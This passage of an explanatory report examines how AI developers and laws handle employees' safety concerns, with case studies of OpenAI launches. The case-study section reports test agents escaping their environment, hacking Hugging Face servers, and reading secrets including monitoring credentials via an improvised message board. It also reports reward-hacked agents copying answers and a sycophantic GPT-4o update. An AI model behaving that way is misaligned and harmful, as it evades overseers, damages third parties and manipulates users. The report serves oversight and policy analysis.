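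The details in an anonymous report can also identify whoever wrote it. Suppose 200 engineers work on a system, 12 of them have seen a worrying test result, and three were at the meeting where a manager dismissed it. A report containing only the claim that testing is inadequate could have come from any of the 200, but it gives an investigator almost nothing to check. Citing the result and the meeting would make the report far more useful, but only three people could have written it.

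The NRC used similar reasoning when Lochbaum appealed its redactions. He argued that nobody could trace anonymous survey answers to individuals. The NRC replied that many objectors' names were already public and that the group was very small, so a result showing that they all felt the same way would reveal what each had said. This argument is strongest for unanimous answers, and the leaked page suggests that the survey had some.

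Anonymity may weaken an employee's legal protection. Under the NRC's test for discrimination, an employee must first provide facts indicating that the people responsible for the punishment knew about the concern. A manager who correctly guesses who wrote an anonymous report can deny having known. Signing the report makes it much easier to show that the manager knew, although it also makes the employee easier to punish.

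Two-way anonymous systems let an investigator ask the sender of a concern for details, such as a document or a date, without learning the sender's name. The sender receives a case number and a password, then logs in later to read the questions, reply, and find out what happened. This works only if the sender comes back, and a technical argument that two people could settle in an hour of conversation may take weeks of messages. The sender's answers can also narrow down who they are.

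The share of anonymous reports that investigators uphold is a poor guide to how many are true. Suppose a company receives 100 named reports and 100 anonymous ones, and 60 of each are true. If investigators can ask only the named senders for more evidence, they might confirm 80% of the true named reports but only 50% of the true anonymous ones. They would then uphold 48 named reports and 30 anonymous ones. If exchanging messages with anonymous senders let them confirm 65% of the true anonymous reports, they would uphold 39.

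A trusted colleague can sometimes help a frightened employee more than a password-protected reporting channel can. In NAVEX Global's *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*, Welch argues that second-hand reports are more credible than people used to think. A colleague who is willing to be named could therefore report a danger without revealing who first saw it. A guardian or ombudsman can also check the employee's expertise in confidence, vouch for it to the decision-maker and relay technical questions and answers between them. The employee then has to trust one person with their name, and that person needs enough technical knowledge to relay the answers accurately.

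## What AI developers' policies and the law require after a concern is raised

Until October 2024, no major AI company had published its rules for staff who raise concerns, so outsiders could not tell whether a worried employee had anyone trustworthy to go to. OpenAI published the first after a dispute over the agreements it asked departing staff to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the dispute.

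In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on lawbreaking, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. In July, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, insiders said that OpenAI's agreements also appeared to require staff to get permission before going to regulators. OpenAI denied that it had ever barred such reports, and published its whistleblowing policy three months later.

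The first version of OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) defined reportable AI safety matters as violations of laws, regulations or company policies. An engineer who thought an approved test was too weak therefore could not report that concern as an AI safety matter. OpenAI filled this gap in January 2026.

### The two routes in OpenAI's policy

In its revised policy, OpenAI (2026) separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking a law, a regulation or a company policy, or endangering people's health and safety at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Staff can report either to the Compliance team or through the Integrity Line, an anonymous reporting system that the company set up in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026).

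OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it gives a credible report to an investigator, who collects documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator then agrees on the outcome with the appropriate manager. The employee who made the report should get an update within 30 days. For some matters, including retaliation, OpenAI may contact them again 30 to 45 days after the case closes.

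OpenAI gives a safety concern a different kind of review, which it says is "not considered a formal investigation". The Compliance team and experts on the subject ask whether the right people are making the decision, or have already made it, with sufficient information. If so, they can end the review. Otherwise they can take the concern to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI sets no deadline for the review but promises to tell the employee when it has ended.

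This review could catch one common failure, a warning that never gets past middle managers. Columbia's managers, for example, did not consult the team that wanted pictures of the wing before refusing to get them. But if the right people have the facts and still make a bad decision, the review has served its purpose and the decision stands.

Employees may also struggle to tell which route applies. OpenAI gives non-compliance with its Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks, as an example of an AI safety concern, but it classes intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. An employee who discovers that somebody skipped a required test may not know whether it was intentional, yet that could determine whether anyone investigates.

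### One launch concern on each route

Suppose OpenAI plans to release a model in ten business days. An engineer learns that testers ran only 50 tasks to see whether the model can help someone break into computer networks. In one version of this invented example, company policy required 200 tasks, and a manager stopped the test early and recorded it as complete. In the other, the policy required 50, and the engineer thinks 50 is too few to reveal a danger.

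| | A manager hid a shortened test | An approved test looks too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
| Question | Did someone break a policy? | Do the right people know enough to decide? |
| Who examines it | An investigator | Compliance and experts on the subject |
| Deadline for a first reply | Two business days | None stated |
| Possible results | Discipline, better procedures | The review ends, or leaders or a safety committee hear the concern |
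| Automatic effect on the launch | None | None |

The engineer with the second complaint has a reasonable statistical argument. If the model fails all 50 tasks, its true success rate on such tasks could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. If it failed all 200 tasks in a larger test, that limit would fall to 1.5%. But if the Safety Advisory Group already knows that testers ran 50 tasks and understands the limits of a test that size, Compliance could reasonably conclude that the group has enough information. The engineer's complaint is then that the group has set the wrong standard, and the process doesn't require anyone to rule on that.

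The misconduct report would get a proper investigation, but possibly too late. Ten business days is about two weeks, so an update on day 30 would come more than two weeks after the launch. An investigator could warn the launch team sooner, but the policy does not require anyone to postpone the release in the meantime.

Shortly after the new policy's release, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit project that advises AI company staff, reviewed it in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI calls the policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company and finds that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. It praises the new deadlines but doesn't mention that they appear only under misconduct. It also notes that employees who disagree with an outcome have no appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee,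 and that OpenAI does not explain how independent the Compliance team is from lawyers and executives.

In July 2026, OpenAI's website still showed the January version of the policy. In August the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the team's duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The policy does not mention that team, so the written escalation route is the same, but Compliance may now have to consult different experts.

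### What Anthropic's staff can report

In December 2025, Anthropic became the second major AI company to publish a whistleblowing policy. Staff can use it to report suspected non-compliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's plan for managing the risks of increasingly powerful models. Anthropic had not published its policies on other kinds of misconduct. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer (Jared Kaplan at the time), or to Anthropic's president if they concern the officer. Staff can report anonymously through a system run by NAVEX.

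OpenAI asks whether the right people have enough information, while Anthropic asks whether it has followed its own rule. Anthropic's question is easier to answer because an investigator can compare the company's actions with the rule. But it doesn't help an employee who thinks the rule itself is too weak.

In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, Anthropic said its whistleblowing policy also covered credible safety concerns that might not violate any specific policy. Its staff may therefore be able to raise a broader range of concerns, under a policy that outsiders can't read.

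### When a company loosens the rule

A channel for reporting broken rules covers less when the company relaxes the rules. In a small example from 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and it then extended the deadline to six months (Anthropic, 2026). An employee could have reported the three-day delay as non-compliance, but an equally slow round would comply with the new rule. Anthropic had a sensible reason, since the extra days had allowed better tests. But an employee who still thought three months was the safe limit would have had no breach to report.

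Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, released in February 2026, went much further. Under an earlier version, if a model needed a set of safeguards called ASL-3 and Anthropic could not put them in place immediately, the company had to act promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.

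If Anthropic moves a safeguard from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry, an engineer who discovers that the safeguard is missing can no longer report non-compliance, even though the evidence is the same and the model is just as dangerous. Discretion similarly limits what employees can report. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development even when its policy does not require a pause. Employees can urge it to pause in such cases, but they can't report a decision not to pause as a violation.

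The rewrite also requires Anthropic to publish safety goals and Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from its released models, so an employee could now report a failure to publish them. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, has been able to request external reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. These reviews are independent, but they examine Anthropic's account of a risk, not an employee's objection to it. Anthropic has also given employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

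The old rule was probably less useful to objectors than it looked. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed a policy threshold for the ability to do AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. An employee who reported that a model had crossed that threshold might still have ended up in an argument over judgement.

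OpenAI's safety route covers concerns whether or not anyone has broken a rule. A company could accept every good-faith concern, as OpenAI does, and also require someone independent to decide each one and explain the decision, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did for its engineers.

### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Much less is known about the other large developers. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Google DeepMind said it would acknowledge a report within seven days, give updates within 30 and provide a final outcome within 90. It said staff could escalate internally and to regulators if it missed these deadlines. These were the strongest stated commitments in the survey. OpenAI and xAI reported having no specific timelines. But Google's public document is a general code of conduct, and AIWI counts Google DeepMind among the companies that have published only fragments of their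 whistleblowing policies or nothing at all.

xAI told the institute that its unpublished policy covered violations of laws and regulations. It did not select the options for breaches of the company's own safety framework or for credible safety concerns that break no rule. An xAI engineer who thought a lawful test was too weak would therefore have been outside the policy. All four companies said that their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval, which nobody outside the companies can check.

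Meta does not appear in the survey. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered Transformer's questions about whether they would publish a policy.

### What California requires

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets minimum standards for these private arrangements. It applies to developers that have used, or begun using, at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties.

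These large developers must give certain employees an anonymous internal channel. They must send each employee who uses it a monthly update on the investigation and on what the company has done in response. AIWI says they must also report whistleblowing activity to their officers and directors every quarter. OpenAI's policy does not mention monthly updates or quarterly reports, though the company may provide them anyway.

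A monthly update is much better than silence, because the employee can see when nothing is happening. Quarterly reports to the board inform people who can overrule a manager. But a developer could train, test and release a model between two reports, and directors do not have to act on the concerns they read about.

The law also covers fewer people and dangers than its publicity might suggest. Its special protections are for employees in California whose work includes assessing or managing risk. These employees must have reasonable cause to believe the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

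If the engineer in the earlier example tests models for dangerous abilities in San Francisco, the law probably covers a warning that the model could help cause a catastrophe. It would not protect a colleague who designs the app's menus and notices the same weakness. An older California law, though, protects both of them if they report a legal violation. AIWI notes that OpenAI appears to let all its staff use its anonymous channel for such concerns.

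SB 53 does affect decisions in one way, by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company skips a test it committed to in its framework, an employee can report the omission as a breach of the law. California can fine developers up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the California and EU rules, including some that the company uses only internally.

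But each company writes its own framework. If a company removes a test from its framework, it may no longer have a legal duty to run the test, and an employee who reports that nobody ran it may no longer have legal protection.

### European rules and the American bill

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to let staff challenge decisions about risk, maintain channels for concerns, keep risk management staff independent, and not punish people who give the authorities information about serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Meta declined, and has to show in another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

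Letting staff challenge a decision comes closer than a monthly update to making managers reconsider it, but Kodama and Chen mention no duty to rule on the challenge. Writing in January 2026, they expected the European Commission to begin enforcing the code that August, when employees with contracts under EU law were also to gain enforceable protection from retaliation.

The EU's general whistleblower rules put more pressure on the company to act on concerns. According to the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, an employee may have legal protection for going to the press if they reported a concern and nobody took appropriate action within the legal time limit. Going public can also be protected when the danger is imminent, or when the authorities might expose the employee to retaliation. A manager who ignores a concern therefore risks seeing it made public, which is a reason to act even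 if the manager disagrees with the employee.

In the United States, federal protection for AI company staff is still a proposal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists it as referred to a Senate committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which is much more likely to reach a vote. Congress had passed neither when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

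As Sayidali and colleagues explain, the bill would protect employees who warn of a serious and specific threat to national security or to the public's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. It would cover reports made inside the company as well as to the authorities. Covering internal reports would be valuable because the Supreme Court has ruled that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, do not protect someone who reports only inside the company.

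According to a figure cited by AIWI, 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US financial regulator involved people who had reported internally first. This doesn't show that internal reporting is particularly dangerous. A large majority was to be expected, because 75% of the people behind successful cases at the regulator in 2021 had also started internally. The two figures describe different groups, and neither measures how likely an employee is to suffer for reporting a concern.

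According to a statement published by Capitol Releases, Grassley's bill would offer whistleblowers who suffer retaliation their job back, lost pay and compensation. These remedies would help the employee but would not change the launch they had warned about. Most of the other rules also focus more on how a company must treat the employee than on what it must decide.

| Rule | Duties to the employee | Duties about the decision |
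|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, misconduct | Acknowledgement, update and outcome | Determine whether someone broke a rule |
| OpenAI, AI safety | Notice that the review has ended | Check that the right people have enough information |
| Anthropic, non-compliance | A reporting channel and protection from retaliation | Follow the Responsible Scaling Policy as it stands |
| California's SB 53 | Monthly updates and protection from retaliation | Follow the company's own published framework |
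| EU code of practice | Reporting channels and protection from retaliation | Allow staff to challenge decisions about risk |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Remedies for retaliation | None |

Nothing in the right-hand column entitles the engineer with the weak test to a reasoned ruling before the model is released.

### An ombudsman or an internal auditor

AI developers could narrow this gap with an ombudsman to help staff settle concerns informally, or an internal auditor to check how the company had handled them. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, none of the companies that said who could receive reports named an ombudsman. Harrison's review had recommended one for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

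An ombudsman would be most useful in the days before a launch. In the invented example, they could ask the Safety Advisory Group whether it knew how little 50 tasks could prove, without revealing which engineer was worried. AI company staff have particular reason to want this confidentiality. Transformer points out that OpenAI can dismiss most of its employees at will, and that those dismissed could lose lucrative future payouts. But an ombudsman can't order another test, so a manager who already knows the facts could still refuse to run one.

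An internal auditor would work more like a government inspector general, with a budget that the launch team can't cut and a direct line to the board. The auditor could check whether the people who approved past launches had received the important test results. If they had not received them in one launch out of five, an auditor who checked ten launches at random would have an 89% chance of finding at least one such case (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Even a small team could detect a common failure, though it would often miss a rare one.

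The auditor could also publish results. AIWI wants companies to publish figures on how their channels are used and what comes of the reports, and suggests indicators such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the retaliation rate and whistleblower satisfaction. A company could do well on all four without changing a launch. Companies should therefore also report how many concerns changed a decision and how many were resolved before the disputed work was done.

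Outside auditors could do part of this job. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni urge OpenAI to keep its September 2026 commitment to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They also ask it to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI had just dismissed all three, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The company denies abandoning the commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Their request exposes a gap in OpenAI's policy, which protects reports to government bodies but does not mention independent researchers.

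### Uncertain risks, fast releases and few regulators

Sceptics can object that nobody knows enough about AI risk to give a useful ruling on a safety concern. A nurse with a catheter checklist knows which step the doctor missed, and the Diablo Canyon dispute was about a written licence limit. But AI developers have little accident history to consult, and OpenAI says safety concerns can involve good-faith disagreements.

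A reviewer doesn't always have to resolve this uncertainty. Suppose a week of harder tests would cost $10 million and avert a fifth of the expected harm from a $5 billion cyberattack. By the earlier rule, the delay is worthwhile if the chance of the attack is above $10 million ÷ ($5 billion × 0.2), or 1%. If one expert puts the chance at 2% and another at 20%, both should favour the tests even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten. If the estimates are 0.1% and 5%, only the second justifies the delay, and the reviewer can ask what evidence would bring them closer together.

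Speed is a harder problem, because even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new target of 11 to 21 business days would be too slow for a launch ten business days away. Delay also averts less harm if a competitor releases a similar model in the meantime. If it averted a tenth of the expected harm instead of a fifth, the 1% threshold would rise to 2%. Companies could save time by inviting objections when they approve the test plan, since changing a plan is easier than postponing a finished product. They could also treat launches differently according to how easily they can be undone, since a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers but can't recall one that people have downloaded.

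Some dangers appear before a company proposes to release a model. Sayidali and colleagues describe how an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A review that started only at the release proposal would have come too late. Staff therefore need a way to object to experiments and internal use, just as NASA's engineers can object to tests as well as flights.

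The lack of a regulator may be the main limit on comparing AI companies with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). When an NRC engineer wins a dispute, the agency can impose the result on a power station. An AI company usually writes its own safety rule, interprets it and bears the cost of following it. An internal auditor could tell the board that a decision was reckless, but if the board agreed with the launch team and no law applied, the auditor could take the dispute nowhere else.

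This was starting to change in late 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress for a new regulator in the Commerce Department, which would evaluate advanced models and could block dangerous ones. One proposal would require the regulator's approval before any advanced model is released. The White House has also given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor can't overrule a company as a regulator could, but an engineer who thinks 50 tasks are too few could at least show the calculation to someone outside the launch team.

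## What happened when AI company staff warned their managers

Staff at OpenAI raised doubts before three decisions that turned out badly. In April 2025 the company released a ChatGPT update that some testers thought felt slightly off. That June it decided not to tell Canadian police about a user who later carried out a school shooting. Two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, months before models under test broke into other companies' computers in July 2026. In all three cases the doubts seem to have reached people who could act on them.

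### Two employees' emails about monitoring

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) revealed that two employees had emailed top executives directly because they worried that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models while testing their capabilities. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. According to the reprint in Business Standard (2026), OpenAI then added no security protocols.

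The reporters saw the messages, so the warning and the reply are well established. But the claim that nothing changed relies on accounts from workers who were not authorised to speak publicly.

The executives replied to the emails and gave a reason for going ahead, so they did not quite ignore them, despite the headline. But the reason covered only the downside of a delay, and some extra monitoring might not have caused one. It left out the chance of a break-out and the harm that better monitoring might avert. If the executives thought that chance was low and had said so, the employees could have answered with evidence from the tests, which they could not do when the reason was a release date.

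According to a summary of the article in The Straits Times, OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues. But independent security researchers told the reporters that the company initially disregarded flaws they had found, which let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications.

### The alarms before the Hugging Face attack

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report on the attack. Around the end of May, an internal team noticed an agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, using a message board that agents had improvised inside a software storage tool. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission.

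On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the suspicious activity to agents using the message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

In July the agents ran their own code on 41 servers at Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general wrote that OpenAI did not know an agent had escaped until Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

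The alarm on 27 June makes it harder to say whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack. The monitoring tool worked that day, and people understood roughly what it had found, but they let the test run. Suppose, using invented numbers, that monitoring spots half of all escapes, staff stop the test after 20% of alarms, and stopping it prevents an attack 80% of the time. This would prevent 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8% of attacks. Monitoring that spots 90% of escapes would raise this to about 14%, while getting staff to stop the test after 90% of alarms, with the original monitoring, would raise it to 36%.

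The on-call staff faced a difficult judgement, because a test of hacking skill is supposed to produce behaviour that looks like hacking. The unauthorised internet access a month earlier was a clearer sign that agents were getting out, but it is unclear whether the people on call in June knew about it. If they did not, better monitoring could have helped by showing both observations to the same person.

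OpenAI's investigation also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when their proper tools were missing or broken. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program instead used a security flaw to reach the original, copied the answer and received a reward. Closer monitoring could have revealed this behavior before July.

Several facts that would help judge the case are not public, including exactly what the two employees proposed and whether they also used a formal channel. A formal report might not have changed the answer, because OpenAI's process for safety concerns checks whether the right people have enough information, and the executives had already read the emails.

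Lawsuits or investigations may reveal some of this. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reports that Republican attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve records of employee concerns. California sued the company in November 2026, alleging that it ignored obvious signs in the weeks before the attack. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, California also alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If many of those incidents came before July and did no visible harm, staff may have learned to treat an escape as routine.

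OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The company objects to California's lawsuit, arguing that every major AI lab has found similar problems. Anthropic and Meta have said that their models hacked real systems during testing.

OpenAI now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The attack seems to have caused this change. When the company slowed some of its work in August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the attack and early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. The two employees had asked for better monitoring months before the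 attack and the evidence about Astra.

### Testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off

The evidence about the GPT-4o update comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release. Before each ChatGPT update, experienced staff talked to the new version in what OpenAI called "vibe checks". These testers raised their doubts as part of their normal work, so they did not need a dissent channel.

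Some of them reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned that its tone and style had changed. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, a model's tendency to please users by flattering and agreeing with them, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of them specifically tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI considered holding the update back based only on the testers' less favorable impressions, but released it because of the users' response.

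The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. The new model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win it. During training, OpenAI had added a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. It then took approval in the A/B tests, which also looked at these ratings, as a sign that the training had gone well. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

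Bayes' rule shows how much difference this could make. Suppose, with invented figures, that one update in five has a serious flaw in its behaviour. Testers feel uneasy about 60% of the flawed updates and 20% of the sound ones. Once they feel uneasy, the probability of a flaw is

(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 43%

Suppose that users like 80% of the sound updates. If they like only 20% of the flawed ones, a good A/B result lowers the probability of a flaw to about 16%, and a release may be reasonable. But if the flaw is flattery, users might like 90% of the flawed updates, and a good result then raises the probability slightly, to about 46%. Before relying on a favourable measurement, managers need to ask how likely it would be if the objector were right.

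The testers could also have made a stronger case by naming a specific behavior, because a manager can't check "it feels off." If they had said "it agrees with users who are wrong," the company could have put the same 100 mistaken claims to the old and new versions and counted how often each one agreed. The testers may not have known what was bothering them, but a short delay would have given them time to find out.

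OpenAI said the release was "the wrong call" and changed its launch rules. Its safety review had mostly blocked launches over direct harms by malicious users, and had used tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. The company said it would now treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try certain updates before release.

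The failure in public use prompted these changes, but the testers' warning influenced their content. Because some staff had sensed a problem that the measurements had not detected, OpenAI could see that it had given their judgement too little weight. The new rule still leaves a lot of discretion to whoever approves the launch. OpenAI did not specify how many uneasy testers it takes to block a release, or give testers the right to refuse their agreement that NASA's technical authorities have. The rule would be easier to judge if OpenAI later postponed a launch on its testers' word alone.

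### The debate about calling the Canadian police

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police, according to Fortune (2026) and The Decoder, which both summarise reporting by The Wall Street Journal. AP (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed it had considered contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The company decided that the conversations did not meet its threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and banned the account instead.

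The user opened a second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about until after the attack. The authorities say that in February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five students and a teacher at the local school, and then herself. About two dozen other people were hurt.

Who made the decision is still in dispute. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints filed in September by people present at the shooting. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators considered the threat credible and recommended telling the police, but that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them.

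| Account | Who decided against telling the police |
|---|---|
| Fortune, on the Journal's report | The staff who debated it |
| The Decoder, on the same report | Management |
| The September lawsuits | Lehane or someone under him, with approval from Sam Altman, the chief executive |
| Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer | Not Lehane, who was not involved |

In one of the complaints, the plaintiffs make their claim about Lehane "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but have yet to prove it. Kwon says that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations played no part. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, makes a broader criticism that applies whichever side is right. He says the only people checking the safety systems are the ones who make money from the product.

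The right remedy depends on which account is true. If investigators recommended a referral and a public relations team overruled them, OpenAI needs to give the decision to someone more independent. If staff discussed the case and applied the company's threshold correctly, an independent reviewer using the same threshold might have made the same decision, and the threshold needed to change.

A lower threshold for referring users to the police has drawbacks too. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI flags 2,000 users a year for describing violence, and that ten of them will go on to attack someone. A strict rule that requires a target, a weapon and a date might refer 20 users, including two of the ten. A looser rule might refer 400, including eight. The police would learn of six more future attackers, but would also have to look into 374 more people who would not attack anyone. That may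 well be worthwhile, provided the police have time to check each report and don't treat every one as an emergency. Even a correct referral might not have prevented the Tumbler Ridge attack, since the police would still have had to decide how to respond.

OpenAI has since loosened its rule. In a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, it said its criteria now allow for cases where a user doesn't discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT but there is still a risk of imminent violence. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. The company wrote that under the new criteria it would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

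The shooting may not have caused the change. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, said in the letter that the company had improved its criteria "several months ago" on the advice of outside experts, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. That could mean before the shooting, but reporters asked OpenAI for the exact date and had not received it when the article was published. The staff debate in June might have prompted the change, but O'Leary did not credit it in the letter.

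If OpenAI did loosen the criteria before the attack, it missed a second chance. It could have rechecked recently banned accounts under the new rule, and OpenAI says this one would have qualified. Staff who lose an argument over a threshold therefore have good reason to ask for a list of the cases it excluded, so that someone can reopen them if the threshold changes.

Solomon said that Altman had agreed to review old cases in this way and report any that met the new standard. OpenAI did not specifically confirm this when BetaKit asked for its article *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. Altman apologised to the town in April 2026 for not alerting the police. British Columbia sued the company in September, and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports the province's allegation that OpenAI never delivered the safety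 reforms it had promised.

### Why successful warnings may stay hidden

None of these cases is a well-documented example of an internal warning that changed a launch or a test before anyone was harmed. The closest is OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026, which delayed Astra's release. Evidence from the company's own tests contributed to that decision, and Astra had not yet reached the public. But OpenAI did not attribute the delay to an employee's objection, and agents had already attacked Hugging Face. The episode is therefore better evidence that test results can delay a launch than that an employee's warning can.

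AI companies may have acted on other warnings without leaving much trace. OpenAI builds each ChatGPT update by testing many small adjustments and combining them. If a tester complains about one adjustment and the team drops it, the only record may be a message and a slightly different model. The people involved might not think of this as escalation, and the team might have dropped the adjustment anyway.

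A company also has reasons not to announce that an engineer stopped a dangerous release. The announcement would reveal to customers and regulators how close the company came to making the release, and might reveal an unreleased model to competitors. The engineer may not be free to discuss it either. The three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed over sensitive information told NPR that the stated reason was a pretext. Whether or not it was, their colleagues now have a reason to be careful about what they discuss outside the company.

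The public is much more likely to hear about warnings that failed than warnings that worked. Suppose staff at AI companies give 100 serious warnings and managers act on 30. Of the 70 they reject, five precede a harm that leads to a lawsuit or a press investigation. If the 30 successes stay private, the public will know of only five warnings, all rejected. The three OpenAI cases became public in much this way, so they help to show how a warning can fail but not how often warnings do.

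The same problem makes it hard to compare companies. OpenAI published detailed accounts of the GPT-4o release and the Hugging Face attack, and most lawsuits against AI companies over harm to or by chatbot users concern ChatGPT. Outsiders therefore have more chances to learn about warnings at OpenAI than at other companies. Staff at Anthropic or Meta may have objected before their own models hacked real systems, and their managers may or may not have listened.

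Lawsuits could eventually reveal some cases in which staff warnings changed a decision, because a company accused of ignoring its staff has a strong reason to disclose the warnings it acted on. The company may also be tempted to claim that staff warnings led to a delay it had already decided on.

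## When AI researchers object together, in public or by resigning

The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring could rely only on their arguments. An executive takes a bigger risk by refusing hundreds of researchers, or a single researcher whose resignation will make the news. If they leave, replacing them may delay the next model, and the publicity may attract regulators and put off recruits. These risks can change a decision even if the executive's view of the danger stays the same.

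### Leaving and speaking up

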